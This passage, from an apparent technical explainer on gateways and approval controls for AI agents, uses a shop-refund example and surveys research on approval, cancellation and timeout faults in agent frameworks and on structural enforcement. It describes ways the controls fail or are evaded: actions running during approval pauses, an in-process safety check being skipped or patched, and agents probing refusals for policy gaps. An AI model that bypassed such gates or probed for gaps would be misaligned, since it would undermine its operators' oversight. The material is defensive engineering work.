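When the $900 call arrives, its digest doesn't match, so the gateway doesn't release it under this approval. Several recent designs work this way. *AGATE* (2026) matches approvals to calls by the session and a digest of the tool and its arguments. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, defines the action a token authorises as a tool, a digest of its parameters and a target.

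The record should name the requester, since Luis may have approved partly because he trusted Dana's judgement. If Sam from the warehouse could use the same approval, he would gain a right that the policy denies him, and the log would connect Luis to a request he never saw.

The expiry time limits how much can change between the decision and the payment. If Dana sends the customer a replacement at noon, the gateway shouldn't use that morning's approval to pay a refund the next day. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also makes an approval depend on the current state of the task and the policy, so a change in either cancels it even if it hasn't expired. The shop's gateway should check the refusal rules again just before it pays, because another employee may have refunded the order while Luis was deciding.

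Limiting each approval to a single use matters most when an attempt fails. *Agenra* (2026) uses up the approval even if the tool then fails. *NOMOS* requires a new approval for a retry, on the grounds that an agent retrying on its own can drift from the call the user approved. Single-use approvals mean some extra clicks for the manager, but they also limit the damage when an agent framework sends the same call twice.

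*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) avoids resubmission. The system stores the complete call when it requests approval and runs the stored copy afterwards, so the agent cannot change the amount. InfoQ's gateway returns a "Pending" status and tells the agent to retry once another system has issued a signed approval token. This also prevents changes if the token contains the digest and the gateway compares it with the digest of the retried call.

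The comparison protects nothing if a later step changes the arguments. In the algorithm in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), the gateway asks for approval, then applies transformations such as cleaning up the arguments, and then runs the tool. Luis could approve one refund and the provider could receive a different one. Applying the transformations before the policy check solves this. InfoQ's sample code has a related gap, which the article acknowledges. The policy compares a digest of the infrastructure plan with a registered one, but nothing ensures that the runner executes the plan the digest came from.

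Finally, the gateway should evaluate the policy before it asks for approval. Otherwise Luis has to review calls that the policy would refuse anyway, and he may start approving calls without reading them. In Microsoft's draft, the gateway checks the limit on how many calls an agent may make only after approval, so a manager can approve a call that the gateway then rejects. This is safe but wastes the manager's time.

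### When nobody answers

If the policy service is down, the gateway should refuse the tool call. This is known as failing closed. If the gateway allowed the call instead (failing open), an attacker could get a refund that the policy forbids by overloading the policy service.

Guerin and Guerin's gate refuses a call if the outside service it consults is unreachable or too slow. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a language model that judges uncertain actions. Its monitor counts a failed request to the model, or an answer that doesn't follow the expected format, as a refusal. Microsoft's draft requires the gateway to block a sensitive call while approval is pending or if nobody has configured an approver.

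Microsoft's draft requires every component to fail closed but makes an exception for the component that queries the database of known software vulnerabilities. If the database is unreachable, that component logs the error and returns an empty list. A program that reads only the list can't distinguish this failure from a query that found no vulnerabilities.

When approvals fail closed, a manager on holiday can block a legitimate refund without anyone noticing. AWS recommends giving each request a time limit and sending it to someone else when the limit expires. *Agent-First Tool API* also lets the agent keep working while it waits. The agent receives a message that the call is awaiting approval, with an identifier, and can continue with other tasks or tell the user. A later message contains the result or the approver's reason for refusing.

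Agents need to recognise that message. According to *The Human Gate* (Wang, 2026), the MCP specification of 28 July 2026 leaves the approval process to each implementation. Wang's company, TrueFoundry, returns a successful result with extra fields that mark the call as waiting. An agent program that doesn't know these fields might take the result to mean that the refund went through.

InfoQ suggests keeping policy decisions under 100 milliseconds, because slow checks lead teams to bypass the gateway and contact the target directly. They can do that only if the gateway isn't the sole executor, but an organization whose gateway keeps timing out will be under pressure to open another route.

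### Payment, result and log

The gateway attaches the payment key only after the call has passed every check. If it attached the key earlier, the stored copy of each held refund would contain it, and anyone who could read the queue could take it. Some companies keep credentials out of the gateway itself. At Snap, a separate service owned by the security team holds the credentials for outside products. DoorDash's gateway stores a grant for each combination of agent, user and server. If Dana has never connected her account to a service, the gateway can pause the call and ask her to connect it, provided her program supports such prompts.

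The gateway then sends the payment provider the same arguments that were checked against the policy. If the provider doesn't reply, the payment may or may not have gone through, so the gateway should record the outcome as unknown and check whether it did before retrying.

This time the provider accepts, and its reply contains the refund number along with the customer's address, the last four digits of the card and a free-text note. The gateway returns only what the agent needs:

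```
{
  "call_id": "c-7f31",
  "status": "executed",
  "result": {
    "refund_id": "r-8820",
    "order_id": "4502",
    "amount_cents": 4000,
    "currency": "USD"
  }
}
```

Without this filter, the address and the note would enter the model's context, and the note could contain an instruction. Selecting a few fixed fields works well for a refund. For tools that return long text, Microsoft's draft specifies a scanner that looks for leaked keys, personal data, suspicious web addresses and phrases typical of prompt injection. By default it blocks the response, but it can instead remove the offending parts or only log them. Such a scanner recognises known patterns, so it will miss an instruction in unfamiliar wording.

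Blocking a response doesn't undo the action. If the gateway replaces the provider's reply with an error, the agent may conclude that the refund failed and propose another one. The `status` field should therefore reach the agent even when the gateway withholds the rest.

The gateway should log the decision before the payment and the outcome after it. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* uses this order. If the gateway wrote only at the end, a crash just after the payment would leave a refund with no record. It should also log the filtered result, because a raw copy would expose addresses and keys to the many people who can read the log.

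Cloudflare sends its log events in the background so that the agent doesn't wait for them, but a crash could lose an event. That risk is reasonable for comments on a code change. For payments, the shop may prefer to log the decision before acting on it and refuse the refund if the log is unavailable. *AGATE* keeps its audit files outside the agent's workspace, since an agent that could edit the log could hide what it had done. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that even then, a record is only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it. A customer who disputes a refund has to take the shop's word for what its log contains.

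### What a refused agent is told

Suppose the agent proposes a $60 refund on order 4502, for which the customer paid $40. The gateway rejects the call, and designers disagree about what it should return to the agent.

In Guerin and Guerin's system, a model plans the task and a separate layer runs the tools. If the gate blocks a tool, the model gets a generic error that it can't distinguish from an ordinary failure. They argue that a model that can see refusals can reword its request or try other tools until it learns what the policy allows. They cite a study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to a defence's behaviour beat all twelve defences tested, with success rates above 90 percent.

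Hempel and colleagues argue that the agent must learn of a refusal. Their monitor can hold an action while the agent continues with a stand-in result, as though the action had succeeded. If the monitor later refuses the action, it can discard the action but can't remove the stand-in result from the agent's context. Without notice of the refusal, the shop's agent would tell the customer that a refund was on its way. The monitor therefore tells the agent which actions were withheld and instructs it to continue with the rest of the task. The agent may propose a withheld action again only if the task explicitly requires it.

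In both designs, the model learns that the step failed, so it doesn't plan around a refund that never happened. The difference is that Guerin and Guerin disguise a refusal as a breakdown, which conflicts with another part of their system. When a tool fails, a repair step may retry with different parameters or substitute another tool. This is sensible after a network error, but after a hidden refusal it looks a lot like the probing they want to prevent.

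Their evidence for hiding refusals is also weak, because the experiments measured speed and answer quality and included no attacks. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke worked within or around the language model, where an attacker who learns how a defence behaves can write a prompt to get past it. A fixed rule in a gateway is different, because an agent that knows the limit is $100 still can't send $101. Knowing the rule helps only if the policy has a gap, such as a limit that ignores earlier refunds on the same order.

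Explaining refusals seems to help a little. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared denials with and without feedback across five models. With feedback, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents met the missing requirement and successfully reissued the call after 9.1 percent of denied actions, up from 5.5 percent. Overall task success rose from 68.9 to 70.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

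Not every model changes its behavior when a tool refuses, however. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that refused when it couldn't answer a question and explained why. Three models then declined to answer 83.7 percent of unanswerable questions on average, up from 24.4 percent. For two others, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 percent. The tool refused because it lacked information, not because the model lacked permission, so the result may not apply to a gateway. *Permission Denied* (2026) is closer to that case because it ran coding agents in restricted environments. Runs that hit the network block recorded 10.5 denials on average, mostly because the agents kept trying.

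A refusal can also leak information, as *Causality Laundering* (2026) emphasises. If the gateway returns "already refunded" for one order number and "no such order" for another, a hijacked agent can learn about orders it has no permission to read. The paper's system still returns an error to the agent, but it records each denied action and the data connected with it.

*AgentCap* (2026) uses refusals to detect probing instead of hiding them. Each refusal leaves an audit record, feeds a detector of unusual behaviour and lowers the agent's trust score, so an agent searching for gaps can be detected while it is still searching. This seems a better answer to Guerin and Guerin's concern than disguising refusals as errors, since it also works against an agent that guesses what the error means.

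The shop can tell the agent that no money moved without revealing every rule. For the $60 refund, the gateway might return:

```
{
  "call_id": "c-7f58",
  "status": "refused",
  "effect": "none",
  "message": "The amount is more than the customer paid. Check the order."
}
```

The agent can already read the order, so the message reveals nothing new and may lead the agent to correct the amount. If the order number belonged to a customer whose records the agent can't read, the gateway would keep `status` and `effect`, replace the message with "Not permitted", and record the reason in the log for Dana's manager to see.

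## How approval, cancellation and timeouts fail inside agent frameworks

The shop could get an approval step from an agent framework instead of building a gateway. Many developers write agents with a framework, a library that supplies the reasoning loop and runs the tools. Most frameworks can also pause a run (one execution of the agent on one task) for a person's decision, cancel it, or give it a deadline. These controls are part of the program that runs the tools, so they depend on how that program schedules its work.

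*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, July 2026) tested approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six agent frameworks. It treats the failures as software faults, with no attacker involved. It assumes a well-meaning operator who follows the documentation, clicks "reject", and expects the action not to happen.

### What the operator expects

Khan lists four expectations:

1. While a run waits for approval, none of its gated actions executes.
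2. A rejected action never executes.
3. A resumed run doesn't repeat an action it has already performed.
4. Once the operator sees that a run has stopped, through cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

No framework explicitly guarantees all of this. Khan infers it from the controls' names, practical guides, and documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes an approval as a way to "pause graph execution" rather than to pause one part of it. Khan therefore calls the failures a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves maintainers to decide which are bugs.

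An action counts as executed once the tool can no longer take it back, for example after it has handed an email over for delivery. If Dana cancels a refund and the program keeps calculating the amount, the cancellation still works as expected as long as the program never sends the payment request.

### Tests without a model

Khan's probes are small workflows built in the real frameworks, with ordinary functions as steps and no language model. The action in each probe adds a line to a log, which shows when the action ran and how many times. Khan defined what would count as a violation before running each probe, so every result is a yes or a no. This design removes the model's unpredictability, but it can show only that a fault is possible, not how often it occurs.

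The six frameworks are LangGraph, LangGraph.js (its JavaScript version), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan chose them to cover different ways of scheduling work. CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no approval step to test.

### An email sent during the pause

Suppose the customer with the broken $140 air purifier also asks for written confirmation of the refund. The model emits `issue_refund` and `send_email` in the same turn, and the shop requires approval only for `issue_refund`. The framework starts both calls in parallel, so it sends the email while the refund is waiting for Luis's approval. Luis rejects the refund, but the customer already has an email confirming the $140.

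All five frameworks with an approval step let a parallel action through in this way. Luis couldn't have prevented it by answering faster, because the action finishes before the framework lets anyone respond. LangGraph, for example, runs work in rounds, and a pause takes effect only at the end of the round. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval and up to three actions. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch.

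Those 363 actions show that an approval does hold back whatever the developer has put behind it. Khan's probes put the approval on one branch and the action on another, so they show that a pause doesn't stop the whole run. That is a narrower finding than a refund escaping its own approval, although Khan sometimes describes it that way. The shop could avoid some of the trouble by requiring approval for every tool that acts on the world. But `send_email` is harmless most of the time, and a developer may not foresee that an email will go out alongside a refund that Luis is about to reject.

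### A refund paid again on resume

Suppose one step of the shop's workflow refunds $40 for a damaged item in a $200 order, then asks Luis whether to add a voucher. When Luis answers, LangGraph restarts the step from its first line and refunds the $40 again. Khan found this fault in LangGraph and LangGraph.js.

LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, documents that a resumed node (a step in the workflow) starts again from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs twice. A reply in a LangChain forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, calls this "the contract" and suggests moving the earlier work into its own step or storing a marker that it has been done. LangChain's *durable execution* page recommends wrapping such work in tasks, whose saved results LangGraph reuses when the run resumes.

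The Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks passed this test because they save the results of completed work along with the paused run. LlamaIndex Workflows also passed. Its *durable workflows* page says that completed steps don't run again, but a step that was still in progress restarts from the beginning, so its effects have to be safe to repeat.

A follow-up paper, *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), found more ways to repeat an action. LangGraph kept its record of completed work across an approval but repeated some of that work after the operating system killed the process. CrewAI repeated completed actions when it restored a saved run, contrary to its documentation. When several processes resumed the same paused run at once, nearly all of them performed the approved action. Two processes on separate machines also duplicated the action in all ten repetitions of the test. A single approval from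 Luis could therefore trigger several refunds if the shop runs several copies of its agent and they all pick up his answer.

### A refund that arrives after the stop

Programs often run slow functions on a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the process, so the rest of the program doesn't have to wait. If Dana cancels a run while `issue_refund` is on such a thread, the framework stops waiting for the thread but doesn't stop it. Dana sees that the run has ended, but the refund still goes through a moment later. All five Python frameworks had this fault. Asynchronous Python functions, which can stop wherever they wait for something, cancelled properly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous functions ran to completion, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt them.

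Timeouts can fail in the same way, but the frameworks differed more. LlamaIndex Workflows passed. OpenAI's framework stopped asynchronous tools on time and rejected timeouts for ordinary synchronous tools, which it couldn't enforce. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished, so Dana would wait past the deadline and the refund would still go through. The Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout setting for a whole run, so Khan imposed a deadline from the surrounding program, and the action took effect after that deadline.

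| Framework and version | Parallel action runs during approval | Action repeats on resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | Yes |
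| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | No, and it rejects timeouts it can't enforce |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval step | Not tested | Yes on a worker thread | Action lands, then CrewAI reports the timeout |

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows that records every completed step. Temporal didn't repeat a completed action, but a parallel action still ran while the workflow waited for approval, and actions could still take effect after a cancellation or a timeout. Temporal's documentation describes cancellation as cooperative, meaning that a tool receives the request to stop only if it regularly reports back to the engine. Khan doesn't count these results as violations of Temporal's guarantees, but they suggest that moving to such an engine would fix only the repeated refunds.

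### How often it happens

To estimate how often a model would trigger the parallel fault, Khan gave models from five companies ten tasks, with 100 runs of each. Every task came with one consequential tool, such as a transfer, and two harmless lookup tools. Khan counted how often the model called the consequential tool in the same turn as a lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent. The rates depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o did it in 75 percent of runs on a cleanup task and in none on a transfer task, where Claude did it in 34 percent.

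Khan first tested all the models through one intermediary service, and three of them almost never made the risky pair of calls. Those three still never made two calls at once when Khan removed the consequential tool, so caution couldn't explain their low rates. Through other services, Llama 3.3 70B made the risky pair in 8 percent of classifiable runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 percent and DeepSeek V4-flash in none. The Gemini and DeepSeek models were newer versions than those in the first test. GPT-4o, which had the highest pooled rate, dates from 2024, so that rate may not hold for current models.

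Khan then connected four live models to a real LangGraph workflow, using three tasks that tended to produce parallel calls. The consequential action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama, 26 for Claude and none for DeepSeek. It happened every time a model produced the risky plan, but Khan acknowledges that LangGraph's scheduling makes this almost certain. The test workflow also put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another, so the result depends on that layout as well as on the model. It doesn't measure how often the shop would lose money with the approval in front of the refund.

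On the evidence so far, the fault seems rare in everyday conversations and common in jobs that naturally involve doing two things at once. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer-service conversations written by other researchers. None of the 71 batches with a consequential call also included a lookup. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time. GPT-4o made two or more changes at once in nine of its 52 batches, and Claude never did. But when Khan wrote tasks that clearly needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o issued both together in all 500 runs.

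### Evidence from other people

One independent researcher, Khan, wrote both *Stop Means Stop* and its follow-up. Khan got the same results in at least three environments, but no other group appears to have rerun the full set of probes. The outside evidence is patchier. Khan found thirteen public reports of such failures in the issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern repeated work and two concern cancellation. The other five concern runs with several pending approvals, and none of them describes a parallel action that went through during a pause. The closest independent report is a forum post, *What is the situation of supersteps in a graph containing interrupted subgraph*, which describes a LangGraph node running in the same round as a paused one, before anybody resumes the run.

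A LangGraph maintainer has acknowledged part of the problem in an issue about nodes that run again when a person has answered only one of two pending approvals. According to Khan, the issue remains open as a proposed enhancement. LangChain's *LangGraph v0.4* announcement describes a new way to answer several approvals at once. This makes parallel approvals easier to handle, but it doesn't hold back a parallel action that has no approval of its own.

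Khan also reported a related defect. According to LangChain, LangGraph's most durable mode saves every checkpoint (a record of the run's progress) before continuing. But Khan found that LangGraph can save a finished task's results and the next checkpoint in either order, so a crash at the wrong moment can make the task run again. Several other developers have reproduced the duplicated action on different operating systems, and contributors have proposed fixes.

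### SoundGate's admission rule

Khan's fix is SoundGate, a small Rust program that runs outside the framework. Before acting, a tool submits the action to SoundGate and proceeds only if SoundGate returns "release". The tool still performs the action itself, so SoundGate works only if every action is submitted to it. Khan arranges this with wrappers around the tools or restrictions in the operating system. SoundGate leaves ordinary policy checks, such as refund limits, to other components.

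It identifies an action by the run it belongs to and a key that names the action within that run. It remembers which actions it has released, which are pending, which ones a person has rejected, and which runs the operator has cancelled. The rule is short:

```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run is in cancelled:         answer "refused: cancelled"
    if (run, key) is in released:   answer "refused: duplicate"
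    if (run, key) is in rejected:   answer "refused: rejected"
    if needs_approval:
        add (run, key) to pending
        answer "held"
    add (run, key) to released
    answer "release"
```

SoundGate checks for cancellation and duplicates before it considers approval, so an approval can't override either check. When a person decides on a held action, SoundGate removes the action from the pending set and releases it only if the person approves and the run is still active. Each decision carries a cryptographic tag, so a program that doesn't know the secret can't forge an approval.

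The air purifier refund might go like this, in a run called `r-88`:

| Event | SoundGate's answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool submits `refund:4519:purifier`, which needs approval | Held | No money moves |
| Luis approves | Release | The tool pays $140 |
| LangGraph resumes the run, restarts the step, and submits the same refund | Refused: duplicate | No second payment |
| Dana cancels the run | Run marked as cancelled | Nothing |
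| A surviving worker thread submits `email:4519:receipt` | Refused: cancelled | No email |

A hold stops only the held action, so the agent can keep looking up orders while Luis decides. Khan replayed the faults from all six frameworks through SoundGate, which blocked every one. In the 1,200 live runs, SoundGate reduced actions during a pause from 215 to zero.

SoundGate can't withdraw an action it has already released. If Dana cancels just after the second event in the table, while the payment request is on its way to the provider, the refund may still go through after she sees that the run has stopped. SoundGate guarantees that it releases nothing new after a cancellation, which is slightly weaker than the fourth expectation.

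### Choosing the key

The protection against repeated actions depends on the key. Programmers call it an idempotency key, because it lets a system recognise a repeated request and avoid acting twice. It has to stay the same when the same action comes back and differ between different actions. Khan suggests three sources for it:

- The developer names the action in the code, as in `refund:4519:purifier`.
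- The program computes a digest of the arguments in their standard form.
- The framework supplies an identifier for each call, which works only if the identifier survives a resume.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) similarly proposes computing the key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a time interval. Including the interval lets the shop issue an identical refund next month, but a retry just after an interval ends would get a new key.

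SoundGate can release the same refund twice, even though it never releases the same run and key twice. Khan cites that guarantee to argue that mistakes in choosing keys are fairly safe, but it doesn't prevent a duplicate refund when the key or the run changes. If the shop's code creates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate treats a repeated refund as a new action and releases it. The same thing happens if Dana starts a new run after a timeout, because SoundGate keeps runs separate. Using a key that is too broad is the opposite mistake, and it is easier to notice. If the key is `refund:4519`, SoundGate refuses a second legitimate refund on that order within the same run, treating it as a duplicate.

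Independent evidence supports using keys. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models in 25,930 episodes with simulated services whose replies were sometimes lost or delayed. After a timeout, a careful agent checks whether its request went through before trying again. When only the confirmation was lost, frontier models duplicated an action in only 0.5 percent of episodes. When the original request was still in progress, the check found nothing, the agent tried again, and both requests took effect in 56 percent of episodes.

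Li proves that better reasoning can't solve this. An agent can't tell a request that will never arrive from one that will arrive after it stops waiting. It must retry in the first case to finish the task, so it also retries in the second. When every service accepted a key, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it when they retried. This suggests that the gateway, not the model, should create the key. It also means that the gateway described earlier, which checks with the payment provider before retrying, should send the same key with each attempt.

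In Li's services, a repeated key returns the original result, so the caller can keep retrying until it gets an answer. SoundGate refuses the repeat. If a tool crashes after SoundGate releases a refund but before the tool sends the payment request, SoundGate refuses every retry in that run and the customer gets nothing. SoundGate therefore ensures at most one refund, not exactly one.

### Speed and proof

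Khan measured the delay SoundGate added in twenty τ-bench retail episodes with immediate approval. SoundGate released all twenty of the agent's writes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write, in episodes that lasted more than half a minute.

SoundGate can save each decision to disk before it answers, to protect against crashes. In this durable mode it handled about 12,000 actions a second, but only with 128 clients sending requests at once, which let one disk write cover many decisions. A single client managed 124 actions a second and typically waited about 10 milliseconds for each. The 1.1 milliseconds presumably come from the mode that keeps decisions in memory. Either delay is small compared with the time a payment request takes, let alone a manager's decision.

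Khan also formally verified a mathematical model of the admission rule, proving that, for any number of runs and keys, it never releases a rejected action, releases the same action twice, or releases anything from a cancelled run. A separate tool explored the possible orderings of two threads using the actual Rust code. Khan then compared the code with the model over 12 million random operations and found no differences, which is strong testing but not a proof that they match.

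This work uncovered two bugs. In one, a tool could resubmit a held action marked as no longer needing approval, and SoundGate would release it. The fix keeps such an action on hold, a check that the short version of the rule above omits. The verification doesn't cover the network code, the disk, the wrapper around each tool, or the choice of keys, so SoundGate would still pay a refund twice if the shop's code gave that refund two different keys.

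### Fixing the framework instead

Khan accepts that a framework could fix the parallel fault from within. When a pause suspends only one of several parallel branches, the framework has to make the other branches' actions wait for the decision, let some of them through, or check each action against the state of the run just before it takes effect. SoundGate does that last check from outside the framework, but LangGraph could do it with a component of its own.

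The argument for an external gate is mostly practical. A company may use several frameworks in several versions. Each framework's maintainers have to accept an internal fix, which must then survive every later release. In the follow-up study, two LangGraph faults appeared in the 1.1 releases and were gone by version 1.2.9, while two others persisted in all five releases Khan tested. A company that relies on its framework's controls would have to retest them after every upgrade.

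Khan also argues, less convincingly, that a check inside the framework inherits the scheduling that caused the fault. If every tool checks the same record just before acting, and the component that keeps the record handles one request at a time, the order in which the framework runs its branches no longer matters. SoundGate itself has a version that runs inside the agent process, and when several processes resume the same approval, Khan's remedy is an optional check in the storage they share. The record and the rule seem to provide most of the protection, while a separate process helps them survive a crash and serve several frameworks.

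An internal fix can leave the agent better informed. When LangGraph resumes a completed task, it returns the saved result, so the agent gets the refund number. SoundGate instead returns a refusal, which Khan's wrapper treats as "not performed", so the shop's agent might tell the customer that the refund failed. Khan's tests counted actions and didn't examine what an agent would say next.

Some vendors, including Akka, already build the hold into their own runtime. Akka can block actions only for agents that run on it, so an existing agent would have to move there. A LangChain forum user proposes a smaller step in *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*. LangGraph's test suite would check that a storage component declared to control writes rejects any write from a worker that has been replaced. Such tests would weaken Khan's practical argument,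 since maintainers could catch a fault before release.

For a new agent, Khan recommends starting with an engine such as Temporal, which at least prevents repeated actions. For an existing agent, the wrapper takes 22 lines of Python and leaves the framework's code unchanged. Finding every tool that acts on the world and routing it through the wrapper is more work than writing the wrapper.

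## Why a structural guarantee differs from a convention

Suppose a shop's developers wrap every tool that acts on the world so that it sends each request to a gateway before acting. The gateway requires a manager's approval before total refunds on an order can exceed $100. This limit is a convention because it holds only while the code in the agent process routes calls as the developers intended. It becomes a structural guarantee if the payment key is kept outside the agent process and the payment provider rejects requests from everyone except the gateway, because the limit then holds whatever the agent process does.

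A structural guarantee and a convention differ in the range of agent behaviour they cover. On an ordinary day, the same refunds go through under either one, and the same ones wait for Luis.

### Which behaviours the promise covers

Let A be everything the agent process could possibly do, including running code that nobody at the shop wrote. Let R be the part of A in which every refund goes through the gateway, and let P be the policy. The two promises are then:

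```
convention:            for every behaviour in R, every refund it causes satisfies P
structural guarantee:  for every behaviour in A, every refund it causes satisfies P
```

A convention can hold in every case it covers and still provide no protection, because nothing keeps the process within those cases. A new tool without a wrapper, a library with a security hole, or a shell command that the model wrote can each take the process outside them.

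*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) shows how easily a process can leave R when the safety check is a library inside it. The program can skip the library and call the tool directly, replace the checking function with one that approves everything, or let the check run and then change the answer to "allowed" before the rest of the program reads it. Each takes a few lines of Python and none requires a bug in the library, since a process can write to its own memory.

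The shop can't prove a structural guarantee by observing correct refunds. A million of them cover only a million cases in R, though one bad refund would disprove the guarantee. The proof has to come from facts about the operating system, the network and the payment provider.

### The premises and their evidence

The argument for a structural guarantee is short:

1. Every refund reaches the payment provider by some path.
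2. Something that the agent process cannot change refuses every path except the one through the gateway.
3. The gateway lets through only refunds that satisfy the policy.

Therefore, no refund the agent causes violates the policy. None of the premises is about the agent's prompt, training or code, so the conclusion holds for all of A.

Every refund takes some path, but the shop can use that fact only if it has a list of the paths. Besides the provider's main interface, they may include a website where staff issue refunds by hand, an old refund service and the accounting program that pays requests from a shared folder. The list is more reliable if the shop starts from the provider's side, by checking which accounts can move money, than if it starts from the agent's tools.

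The gateway is the sole executor if everything else blocks the agent, meaning that the agent has no permission, no credential and no other route to act. The evidence for this is in the kernel's rules, the provider's list of valid keys and the firewall settings, along with a check that the agent process has no right to change any of them. An agent with administrator rights on the machine that holds the firewall can remove the rule that blocks it, so the block lasts only as long as the agent leaves that rule in place.

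The gateway is an ordinary program, so engineers can review it, test it and sometimes verify it. It can still fail even when the agent has no way around it. Son's gateway examined every call in a set of 101 tool calls that Son wrote and labelled, but it let through 7 of the 37 dangerous ones because it relied on a language model's judgement. It is much easier to guarantee a fixed limit, such as $100, than to guarantee that nothing dangerous gets through.

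The conclusion says nothing about refunds that should happen. A gateway that refuses every call satisfies all three premises.

### A formal version

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) turns this kind of argument into theorems. In its design, two parties sign a contract written in a formal language, and the agent attaches a mathematical proof to every tool call. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

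In the Airlock example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip. Its contract lets it commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. If an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the agent can't prove that the call respects the contract, so the Airlock doesn't run it and doesn't have to recognise the email as an attack.

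The Airlock works out for itself what the agent must prove. It has a model of each tool, which describes what may happen while the tool runs. Leaving aside changes that occur while the Airlock checks the proof, the agent must show this:

```
for every state s that satisfies the contract and matches what the agent can see:
    the tool's model covers a call made from s, and
    every state that the model says can occur during the call satisfies the contract
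```

For a $40 refund on order 4502, the agent would have to show that the order's refunds can never exceed what the customer paid, even while the payment is pending.

Ciliberto and colleagues first prove that the contract holds at every instant, for any sequence of requests and proofs that the agent submits. The theorem assumes that the model of a tool covers everything that can happen while the tool runs. If the agent can act on its own during that time, the model has to cover the agent's actions too, so whether the assumption holds depends on which agent is running.

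Suppose the shop's agent has kept an old payment key. The gateway checks that nobody has refunded order 4502 and starts a $40 refund. At the same moment, the agent uses the old key to pay the customer another $40. The gateway's record shows $40, but the customer has received $80.

The shop could allow for this by modelling its particular agent, but the guarantee would then hold only while the agent behaved as modelled. It could instead model anything any agent might do. But if that includes breaking the contract during any call, the agent can never prove a call safe, so the Airlock runs nothing.

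Ciliberto and colleagues avoid both problems by restricting what the agent can reach. They call this assumption isolation, and it requires that:

- apart from submitting requests, nothing the agent does changes the world, the Airlock's records or a running tool
- a tool receives from the agent only its input, which is fixed when the call starts
- what happens during the call doesn't depend on the agent's computation

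Under isolation, anything that can happen during a tool call with the agent present can provably also happen when none of the agent's processes is running. Engineers can therefore study the payment tool once, without an agent, and apply the result to every agent, including a hostile one. This step extends a promise from R to A.

The paper also formalises the work in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but operators still have to establish isolation in each deployment. They usually do this by running the agent in a container with no access to the Airlock's files or credentials and no network route, except perhaps to the company that runs the model.

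Isolation is sufficient but not necessary, because an agent can keep direct access to a service if nothing it could do through that access breaks the contract. For example, the shop's agent could read orders straight from the database if its account can't write to them and the policy concerns only refunds. The premise about other paths therefore only has to require that each one is either closed or harmless no matter what the agent sends through it.

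Two further assumptions connect the gateway's records to the world. Fidelity means the records continue to describe the world accurately. Adequacy means obeying the written rule gives the parties the protection they wanted. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a payment that was within budget according to the records, although the service also charged a fee. Similarly, the shop might cap refunds at the order's value and still lose money on transaction fees, even if isolation holds.

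### Five levels of enforcement

SoundGate's guarantee likewise holds only if every tool requests its approval before acting. Khan describes five ways to ensure this, two of which rely on developers and three on the operating system's kernel.

| Level | What enforces it | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around each tool | The developers | Every tool they wrapped | Any tool they forgot |
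| Static code check | A program that reads the source code | Direct calls to listed tools outside the wrapper | Functions chosen while the program runs, and code inside other people's libraries |
| Network namespace | The kernel, by removing routes | All network traffic leaving the process | Files, local messages and shared memory |
| Connection filter | The kernel, at each attempt to connect or send | Internet traffic to any address but the gate's | Files, local messages and shared memory |
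| Limits on files and local channels | The kernel, at each restricted operation | File writes, local sockets and shared memory | Any channel the limits omit |

A static check reads source code without running it, so it can find a developer's mistake before the agent goes live. It is weakest at the most important line of an ordinary agent, where the reasoning loop shown at the start looks up a function by the name the model produced. The check can't determine from the code alone which function that will be. Khan claims only that the check makes an accidental bypass less likely.

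A network namespace gives a group of processes its own set of network connections. Khan put a tool and the gate in a namespace with no connection to the outside. When the tool tried to reach an external address directly, the kernel returned a "network unreachable" error, while requests to the gate still worked. Khan also repeated the repair tests for all five Python frameworks inside such a namespace, and SoundGate passed them all. Those tests used scripted plans instead of live models, so the agents did not need to contact a model provider. The shop's agent does, so its boundary must also allow a connection to the provider.

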